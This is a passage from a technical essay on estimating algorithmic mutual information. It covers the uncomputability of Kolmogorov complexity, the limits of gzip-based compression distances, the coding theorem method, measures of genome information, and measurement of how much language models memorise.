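Harwood and colleagues leave a version with algorithmic mutual information for future work, along with agents that have memory, make random choices, see only part of the state or fall slightly short of the optimum. The chain rule gives part of this algorithmic version. If a finite string w describes the environment, the rewards have a short description, and a fixed rule breaks any ties, then a short program can compute the optimal policy π from w, so I(π:w) is about K(π). Under the uniform prior, every policy is equally likely to be the best, so K(π) is usually close to n log₂ m. In a particular environment it can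 be far lower. For example, if "always choose A" is optimal, the policy takes only a few bits to describe, so it can carry only a few bits of information about the environment. For a single agent and world, n log₂ m is therefore an approximate upper bound on this information, not its exact value.

### Sharing structure without looking

Inferring knowledge from control assumes that an agent shares information with its world because it needed that information. But two systems can also share information because they were built alike. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study this possibility for agents that treat themselves as part of the world they predict. They call an agent's policy together with its environment, which may contain other agents, a "universe", and use a universal prior over programs that generate whole universes.

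Adding up the weights of all universes with a given policy gives that policy's own weight, and the weight of an environment is defined in the same way. The "degree of structural similarity" between a policy π and an environment ν is

S(π,ν) = log [w(π,ν) / (w(π) w(ν))]

where w(π,ν) is the weight of the universe they form. This has the same form as the expression for algorithmic mutual information in terms of the universal prior. It would be zero for every pair if the prior treated policies and environments as independent.

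Meulemans and colleagues prove that the universal prior never does this, whichever reference machine we choose, and that S has no upper limit. Their proof uses environments that imitate the policy. At every step, the agent is as likely to receive the first of two signals as it is to take the first of two actions. A program that generates the agent's behaviour then needs only a fixed amount of extra code to generate the environment as well. If the universe has a weight of 2^(−1000), the policy and the environment each have a weight of about 2^(−1000), so S is about 1,000 bits. There are infinitely many such universes and their weights add up to at most 1, so some have weights as small as we like, and S can be arbitrarily large.

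A second theorem covers pairs of a policy and an environment that do different things but call the same subroutine, such as two AI systems built on one base model. It assumes that someone could work out what the subroutine does by observing either program, and that infinitely many universes have the given structure. Again, for any amount of structure, some of these pairs share that much.

The first theorem doesn't require the agent to control its environment. The signals never depend on its current action, though they may depend on its earlier ones. In infinitely many of these universes, the chances of each signal and each action depend only on the time step, so the agent neither influences nor learns anything, yet S can be as large as we like. A large I(W:R) can therefore come from a common origin without successful control. The theorems imply only that the prior gives extra weight to universes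 in which an agent and its surroundings are related, not that any particular agent shares information with its surroundings.

An agent may also be unable to use the information it shares with its world. Suppose it plays a repeated game against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. In an example from Meulemans and colleagues, the agent treats its own choice as evidence about the other player's, and cooperates only once it thinks the other player is more likely than not to be a copy. If it starts by giving this a probability of 1%, and expects a player that isn't a copy to match its move half the time, both players defect for seven rounds. By then the matching moves have raised the probability above 50%, and they cooperate. Yet the two programs were identical from the start, so the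 information they shared was already at its maximum before the first round.

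## Can the quantity be computed or estimated?

Nearly every example so far has used strings whose shortest programs are easy to guess. This is no longer true when a is the memory of a robot vacuum cleaner and w is a description of the house, because both strings are long. To calculate I(a:w), an investigator needs the length of the shortest program for each string and for the pair.

### No program can calculate complexity

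Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, meaning no program can calculate K(x) for every string x. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) proves this with a version of Berry's paradox, which concerns the phrase "the smallest number that nobody can define in under twelve words". The phrase has eleven words, so it seems to define a number that nobody can define in under twelve.

No program can calculate K(x) for every string x. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. A second program could use it to calculate the complexity of each string in order, then print the first string with a complexity of at least a million bits. Besides the first program, the second needs only the number 1,000,000 and a few instructions, so it would be perhaps 11,000 bits long. But no program shorter than a million bits can print that string, so the 10,000-bit program cannot exist. The same argument rules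 out longer programs for calculating K, because we can always raise the million-bit threshold.

The argument works even if the calculator gives only lower bounds, as long as they are correct and can be arbitrarily large. Bauwens and Blinnikov (2020) use this stronger version in *The normalized algorithmic information distance can not be approximated*. Therefore, for any sound method of proving that strings are complex, there is a limit that it cannot prove any string's complexity exceeds, even though nearly all long strings have complexities above it.

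Upper bounds on K(x) are easier to get, because K(x) is semicomputable from above. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) describes the procedure. We run all programs up to slightly more than the length of x for a certain number of steps, record the length of the shortest one that has printed x and stopped, and then allow more steps. The recorded length never rises, and it eventually reaches K(x). But we can't tell in general whether a shorter program that is still running will print x later, so we don't know how close the estimate is. However many steps we allow, and whatever error we name, the estimate is too high by at least that much for infinitely many strings.

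Knowing x hardly helps in computing its complexity. Vitányi reports that, for every length n, there are n-bit strings whose complexity takes about log n bits to specify even given the string, about as many as without it. A fast algorithm can, however, turn any string into a fairly short list of candidate programs that includes one within a constant number of bits of the shortest. The investigator still has to find out which candidates print the string, and some may run forever.

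An investigator who knows how the string arose can put a probabilistic lower bound on K(x). If x comes from a distribution P, the chance that K(x) is more than k bits below log₂(1/P(x)) is at most 2^(−k). This is because every such string has a probability below 2^(−k) × 2^(−K(x)), and the numbers 2^(−K(x)) add up to at most 1. Vitányi cites a 2014 method that gives similar guarantees when the source belongs to a known class. Both guarantees require the kind of assumption about the source that the algorithmic approach was supposed to avoid.

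### Mutual information moves both ways

I(x:y) adds two complexities and subtracts a third. As a search finds shorter programs, the estimates of all three fall, so the estimate of I(x:y) can go up or down. Suppose x and y both contain the first million binary digits of π and have nothing else in common, and the shortest program for these digits is 300 bits long. A search that detects the shared digits but hasn't found this program gives an estimate of about a million bits, which falls to about 300 once the program is found.

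| What the search has found | Estimate of K(x) | Estimate of K(y) | Estimate of K(x,y) | Estimate of I(x:y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 0 |
| x and y are identical | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Both are digits of π | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

An investigator who stopped at the second stage would have greatly overestimated the shared information. A cleverer procedure can't certify large amounts of it either. Suppose a program could list pairs of strings with arbitrarily large, correct lower bounds on their mutual information. Then a program of perhaps a few thousand bits could print the first pair certified as sharing at least a million bits. But two strings can't share much more information than the smaller of their complexities, so that bound would be false. *Upper-semicomputable sumtests for lower semicomputable semimeasures*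 (Bauwens, 2013) gives this argument for a more general class of independence tests. It also describes scores based on time-bounded complexity that approach I(x:y) as the time limit grows, but no single time limit is enough for every pair.

Researchers who compare files often use a related quantity, the normalized information distance:

e(x,y) = max{K(x|y), K(y|x)} / max{K(x), K(y)}

The normalized information distance between two random strings of equal length is close to 0 if they are identical, 0.5 if they share half their bits, and 1 if they are unrelated. Terwijn, Torenvliet and Vitányi (2009) prove in *Nonapproximablity of the Normalized Information Distance* that it is not semicomputable from above or below, meaning that no program can produce estimates that converge to it while only falling or only rising. Estimates that only fall cannot converge to within (log n)/n of the distance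 for all pairs of n-bit strings, though for million-bit strings this excludes only an accuracy of about 0.00002. If the estimates only rise, they cannot converge to within any fixed error below 1/2 for all pairs.

Bauwens and Blinnikov give a short proof of the second result. Suppose a rising estimate always ended within 0.4 of the distance. Some pairs have a distance close to 1, so their estimates would eventually pass 0.5. A short program could take a length n and search for the first pair of n-bit strings whose estimate passes 0.5. Given either string, the program could compute the other, because n is the length of both. For suitable large n, the distance between them would then be close to 0, so their estimate could not be above 0.5, which contradicts how the pair was chosen.

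Bauwens and Blinnikov show that falling estimates can't guarantee an error below 1/2 either. A constant guess of 1/2 is never off by much more than 1/2, so no one-sided computation has a substantially better guarantee than this guess. If a computation ends at the exact distance for every pair, the number of times it reverses direction must grow at least in proportion to n/log n for some pairs of n-bit strings.

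### Using gzip instead

In practice, people replace the shortest program with a compressed file. If C(x) is the size of x after compression by a program such as gzip, and xy is the two files joined end to end, the substitute for I(x:y) is

C(x) + C(y) − C(xy)

Cilibrasi and Vitanyi, in *Clustering by Compression*, do the same for the distance. Their normalized compression distance is

NCD(x,y) = [C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}] / max{C(x), C(y)}

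Suppose a world consists of 1,000 objects, each in one of 1,000 boxes chosen at random. A text file w lists the box numbers as 3,000 digits, which contain about 1,250 bytes of information. Since gzip isn't perfectly efficient, it might compress the file to 1,440 bytes. The table gives plausible results for four memories. In the third, each digit d is stored as 9 − d.

| Memory a | C(a) | C(aw) | C(a) + C(w) − C(aw) | NCD | Actual shared information |
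|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of w | 1,440 | 1,480 | 1,400 | 0.03 | 1,250 |
| First half of w | 730 | 1,460 | 710 | 0.51 | 620 |
| Every digit of w replaced | 1,440 | 2,860 | 20 | 0.99 | 1,250 |
| Unrelated digits | 1,440 | 2,860 | 20 | 0.99 | 0 |

The first, second and last rows are roughly right. In the third, a trivial change of code hides all the shared information from gzip, which saves space only when a sequence of bytes recurs exactly or some bytes are more common than others. Shannon's measure and I(a:w) were attractive partly because simple recodings make little or no difference to them, and the gzip estimate loses this advantage.

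The distance has nevertheless worked well for sorting files. Cilibrasi and Vitanyi used it to build a family tree of 24 species from their mitochondrial DNA that matched the accepted biology. They also used it to sort 36 pieces of music into pop, jazz and classical, with six errors. In both cases, the related files were in the same format and had long stretches of similar content. An investigator can't assume this about a machine's memory and its surroundings.

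A compressor can also miss repetition when the copies are too far apart in the file. gzip usually finds matches only within the previous 32 kilobytes, so if the memory is a perfect copy of a random 100,000-byte world, every match is out of range and the score is about zero. *Common Pitfalls Using the Normalized Compression Distance* (2005) shows that with some compressors, two copies of a file can compress to a noticeably larger size than one. According to *Information Distance: New Developments* (2012), the distance from a mitochondrial DNA sequence to itself was between 0.002 and 0.006 with the compressor PPMZ, but between 0.5 and 1 with gzip.

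Compressors also miss patterns that take calculation to find. Gzip would shrink a million decimal digits of π to roughly 470,000 bytes, but only because a digit doesn't need a whole byte. A compressor with a large enough window would therefore give an estimate of about 470,000 bytes for the information shared by two copies, when they share only a few hundred bits.

So the score is too low for the recoded memory and too high for π. C(x) is an upper bound on K(x), allowing for the length of the decompression program, but subtracting one upper bound from another doesn't give a bound on the difference. The score rises when the compressor misses patterns within the separate files and falls when it misses connections between them, and the investigator can't tell which error is larger. Ruffini's gap for regulators has the same weakness when fixed code lengths replace the complexities, as Ruffini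 suggests.

### Would a better compressor help?

Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas (2026) report in *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* that gzip compresses a gigabyte of Wikipedia to about 323 megabytes, while the best entry in a public competition compresses it to about 97. Both figures include the size of the program, so gzip's estimate of the text's complexity is at least 226 megabytes too high.

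Better compression doesn't reliably improve the comparison of two files. Large language models compress text very well but give unpredictable results when used to calculate this distance. Hurwitz and colleagues think this is probably because two unrelated texts joined together don't resemble anything in the training data.

The result also depends on how the files are joined. In their tests on images of handwritten digits, joining the files end to end hardly improved compression, and the resulting classifications were poor. Adding the images pixel by pixel made some classifiers up to 88% accurate. K(x,y) doesn't depend on how the strings are joined, because a program can arrange them in any way.

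A compressor also has a prior built into it. If no compressed file is the beginning of another, the numbers 2^(−C(x)) add up to at most 1, and we can treat them as probabilities. Under this distribution, the pointwise mutual information of x and y is C(x) + C(y) − C(xy). The distribution for gzip gives higher probability to files in which passages recur within 32 kilobytes, but it gives a recoded copy no more probability than an unrelated file. An investigator who chooses gzip adopts these probabilities, just as one who chooses a reference machine adopts its universal prior.

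Anyone who believes the compressed size is close to the true complexity must also assume something about the data. In earlier work, Vitányi assumed that natural data contain mainly the regularities that a good compressor finds, and nothing like the digits of π. In *Revisiting entropy and entropy-related magnitudes of a symbolic sequence and their estimation* (2026), Aragón-Pérez, Mesa-Rodríguez and colleagues estimate information from one recorded signal by counting the distinct passages in it, much as gzip's family of methods does. They say that with only one or a few recordings, one must assume ergodicity, which means that the frequencies within one long recording match those across all the recordings the source could have produced. Under that assumption, one recording can replace the ensemble of runs that Flint's investigator would otherwise need.

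Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, show how much correction a raw compression score can need. To find out whether language models that write alike also make the same mistakes, they gave 100 open-ended prompts to 38 models and calculated the compression distance between each pair's answers. The raw distance also depends on answer length and how often each character appears, so they shuffled the bytes of every answer 20 times, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of the original distance that the shuffled text didn't predict.

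Pairs of models with a larger corrected distance gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten groups of test questions. After Tieman and Markou allowed for the models' ability and for similarity of meaning, the average correlation was a modest −0.216. The corrected score is therefore useful for prediction, but it no longer depends only on the two texts, because it measures whether two models are further apart than one would expect from the pattern across all 703 pairs.

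### Very short strings

Ordinary compressors are useless for a 12-bit string because the compressed file is longer than the original. The coding theorem method instead uses the theorem that K(x) is within a constant of −log₂ m(x), where m is the universal prior. It estimates m(x) by running a huge number of very small Turing machines and counting how often each string comes out. If one in 1,024 of the machines that stop prints a certain string, the estimated complexity of that string is 10 bits. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) extends the method to small grids of symbols.

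Uncomputability doesn't rule out such an experiment. Mathematicians know the longest that any machine with up to four internal states can run before stopping, so the experimenter can tell which of these machines never stop.

Vitányi objects that the method ignores the constant in the coding theorem. The proof needs a program that decodes a complicated code, and Vitányi puts the constant at well over 100 bits. The experiments estimate complexities below about 20 bits, so the constant could be far larger than the estimates. Vitányi concludes that the method is only suggestive and that nobody can prove it correct in its present form.

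*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) defends the method by arguing that its counts have a principled connection with algorithmic probability because it samples actual programs, whereas a statistical compressor doesn't come to approximate algorithmic probability just by predicting better. This is a fair point about the method's aim, but it doesn't make the constant smaller. The counts also depend on the chosen kind of machine, and this choice matters most for short strings.

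The block decomposition method extends the estimates to longer strings. It cuts a string into short blocks, looks up the estimated complexity of each distinct block, and adds log₂ of the number of times that block occurs. Suppose the blocks are 12 bits long and the string is a 12-bit pattern repeated 100 times. If the pattern has an estimated complexity of 30 bits, the total is 30 + log₂ 100, or about 37 bits. If the pattern is 13 bits long instead, successive cuts fall at different points in it and usually produce 13 distinct blocks. At 30 bits per block, plus the log₂ term for each block's repeats, the total is about 430 bits, although the second string is hardly more complex than the first. The 2026 paper acknowledges that the results depend on how the string is cut, and that the method can't reproduce the full complexity of an arbitrary large system.

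### Genomes and their environments

Biologists have tried to estimate how much information a genome contains about the environment in which it evolved. In *Physical Complexity of Symbolic Sequences*, Adami and Cerf call this quantity physical complexity, written here as I(s:e), where s is the genome and e is a description of the environment. But *Physical Complexity of Variable Length Symbolic Sequences* (2011) explains that an investigator with only one genome can't tell which parts reflect the environment and which are accidents.

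Adami and Cerf therefore use a population of genomes that have adapted to the same environment. If every genome has the same letter at a position, they assume that changing it would do harm, and count the position as information. If all four letters are equally common, they count the position as random. A position's score is 2 bits, the most it can hold, minus its Shannon entropy in the population. If 60 of a genome's 100 positions never vary and the other 40 vary freely, the estimate is 120 bits. A position where 90% of the population has the same letter and the rest are evenly divided among the other three adds about 1.4 bits. Adami and Cerf applied the method to transfer RNA, a molecule that cells use to build proteins.

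The method is practical because it doesn't require a description of the environment, but it uses the population in place of a prior. Ebtekar and Hutter credit Zurek with the result that entropy can replace complexity only on average and for a reader who already has the distribution. The estimate therefore applies to the population as a whole. If every member descends from one recent ancestor, hardly any position in the genome varies, so the method counts nearly the whole genome as information about the environment, even if most of it does nothing.

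Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?*, criticise a very similar method, which counts 2 bits for every position where natural selection removes changes. In humans, such positions make up at least 7% of the genome, which gives about 49 megabytes. The problem is that the effect of one letter can depend on the others (epistasis).

They illustrate this with a standard model in which a population starts with a random genome of 5 million letters and adopts one beneficial mutation after another. Without epistasis, about three quarters of the letters change before the population reaches the best possible genome. With the strongest epistasis, every letter affects the value of every other, and evolution stops after about 17 mutations because any further single change would be harmful. Selection now protects all 5 million positions, so the method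 gives 10 million bits. But only about one letter in 300,000 has changed, and the rest are still the random letters the population started with.

The algorithmic definition gives a much more sensible answer here. Let e be a list of the fitness of every possible genome in this environment. With the strongest epistasis these values are random, so the chance that a given genome is fitter than all 15 million of its one-letter variants is about 1 in 15 million. Having the list therefore shortens the description of a typical genome of this kind by about log₂ 15,000,000, or 24 bits. I(s:e) is then roughly 24 bits, so the error comes from the estimate, not the definition.

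A different population would also have given a better estimate. If many populations evolved separately in this environment from different random genomes, almost every position would vary between them and the score would be close to zero. The investigators of the shipping container had the same problem when they chose which runs to include. Peck and Waxman propose a replacement, "reproductive information", which measures how much the theory of natural selection reduces our uncertainty about an organism when we already know the fitness of each type. Their measure uses the probabilities the theory gives to the types, so it too depends on a distribution.

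### What a language model has memorised

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, apply almost exactly Thompson's formula to neural networks. The training data x take the place of the world, and the trained model θ̂ takes the place of the agent. The amount the model has memorised is

K(x) − K(x|θ̂)

They prefer this to the common test of whether a model can reproduce a passage, because suitable prompting can make a model produce almost any text. They use Kolmogorov complexity because Shannon's definition needs a distribution over models and datasets, and they had only one of each.

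K(x|θ̂) can be estimated by the length of a code based on the model's own predictions. If the model gives a passage a probability of 2^(−150), arithmetic coding, a standard technique, can store the passage in about 150 bits for anyone who has the model. That length, plus the length of the short program that runs the model and decodes the passage, is an upper bound on K(x|θ̂).

Morris and colleagues first trained small models of the GPT-2 type, with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on random datasets of many sizes, which gave the models no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, and therefore contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As the datasets grew, the amount each model memorised rose and then levelled off. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, it levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough to store some 36,000 sequences in full.

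The models' capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter when each parameter took up 16 bits of storage and 3.83 when it took up 32, so most of the extra storage went unused. Morris and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds on capacity because training doesn't always find the best possible weights.

Using random data also avoids errors of unknown sign. Morris and colleagues generated the data, so they knew its distribution, and K(x) is almost certainly no more than a few bits below the 704 bits per sequence. The model's code length can only overstate K(x|θ̂), apart from the fixed decoding program. Subtracting that length therefore gives an estimate that is almost certainly no higher than the true value, up to a constant. This doesn't contradict Bauwens's theorem, because the guarantee allows a tiny chance of error and depends on knowing that the data were random. An owner could test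 how much a robot's memory can hold in the same way, by exposing it to a random world, but the distribution of data from a real house isn't known.

Text is harder because a model can predict a passage well without having seen it. Someone who can add doesn't need to have memorised a particular sum. Morris and colleagues therefore introduce a reference model θ, which stands for general knowledge of the language, and define unintended memorisation as

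K(x|θ) − K(x|θ,θ̂)

In practice, the reference model's code length serves as the estimate for the first term, and the shorter of the two models' code lengths serves as the estimate for the second. If a passage takes 200 bits with the reference model and 150 with the trained one, the trained model has memorised 50 bits of it. The reference model was either a model of the same size trained on the whole dataset or a larger model that predicted the test data better.

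Unintended memorisation rose with model size and fell as the training set grew. Once a dataset contained more information than a model could hold, the model began to do better on new text, perhaps because it had to store patterns that many passages share. With very large training sets, the models could still complete some training passages from their openings, but they completed unseen passages almost as often.

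Morris and colleagues also used the ratio of capacity to dataset size to predict how well a model's loss on a passage reveals whether the passage was in its training data. On their scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For a model with 1.56 billion parameters, they predicted a score of 0.95 with about 19 million training sequences and 0.55 with about 171 million. The observed scores were 0.96 and 0.55. This is good evidence that the capacity figure reflects a real property of the models, even at sizes well beyond those used to estimate it.

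The figure for a passage still depends on the reference model. If a better reference model encodes the passage above in 160 bits, the memorised amount falls from 50 bits to 10, even though the trained model hasn't changed. With a reference model that encodes it in 140 bits, the amount falls to zero. The reference model is a probability distribution over texts and serves here as the observer's prior. As with any background data, whatever the reference model already contains no longer counts, and that could include a robot vacuum cleaner's model of human psychology.
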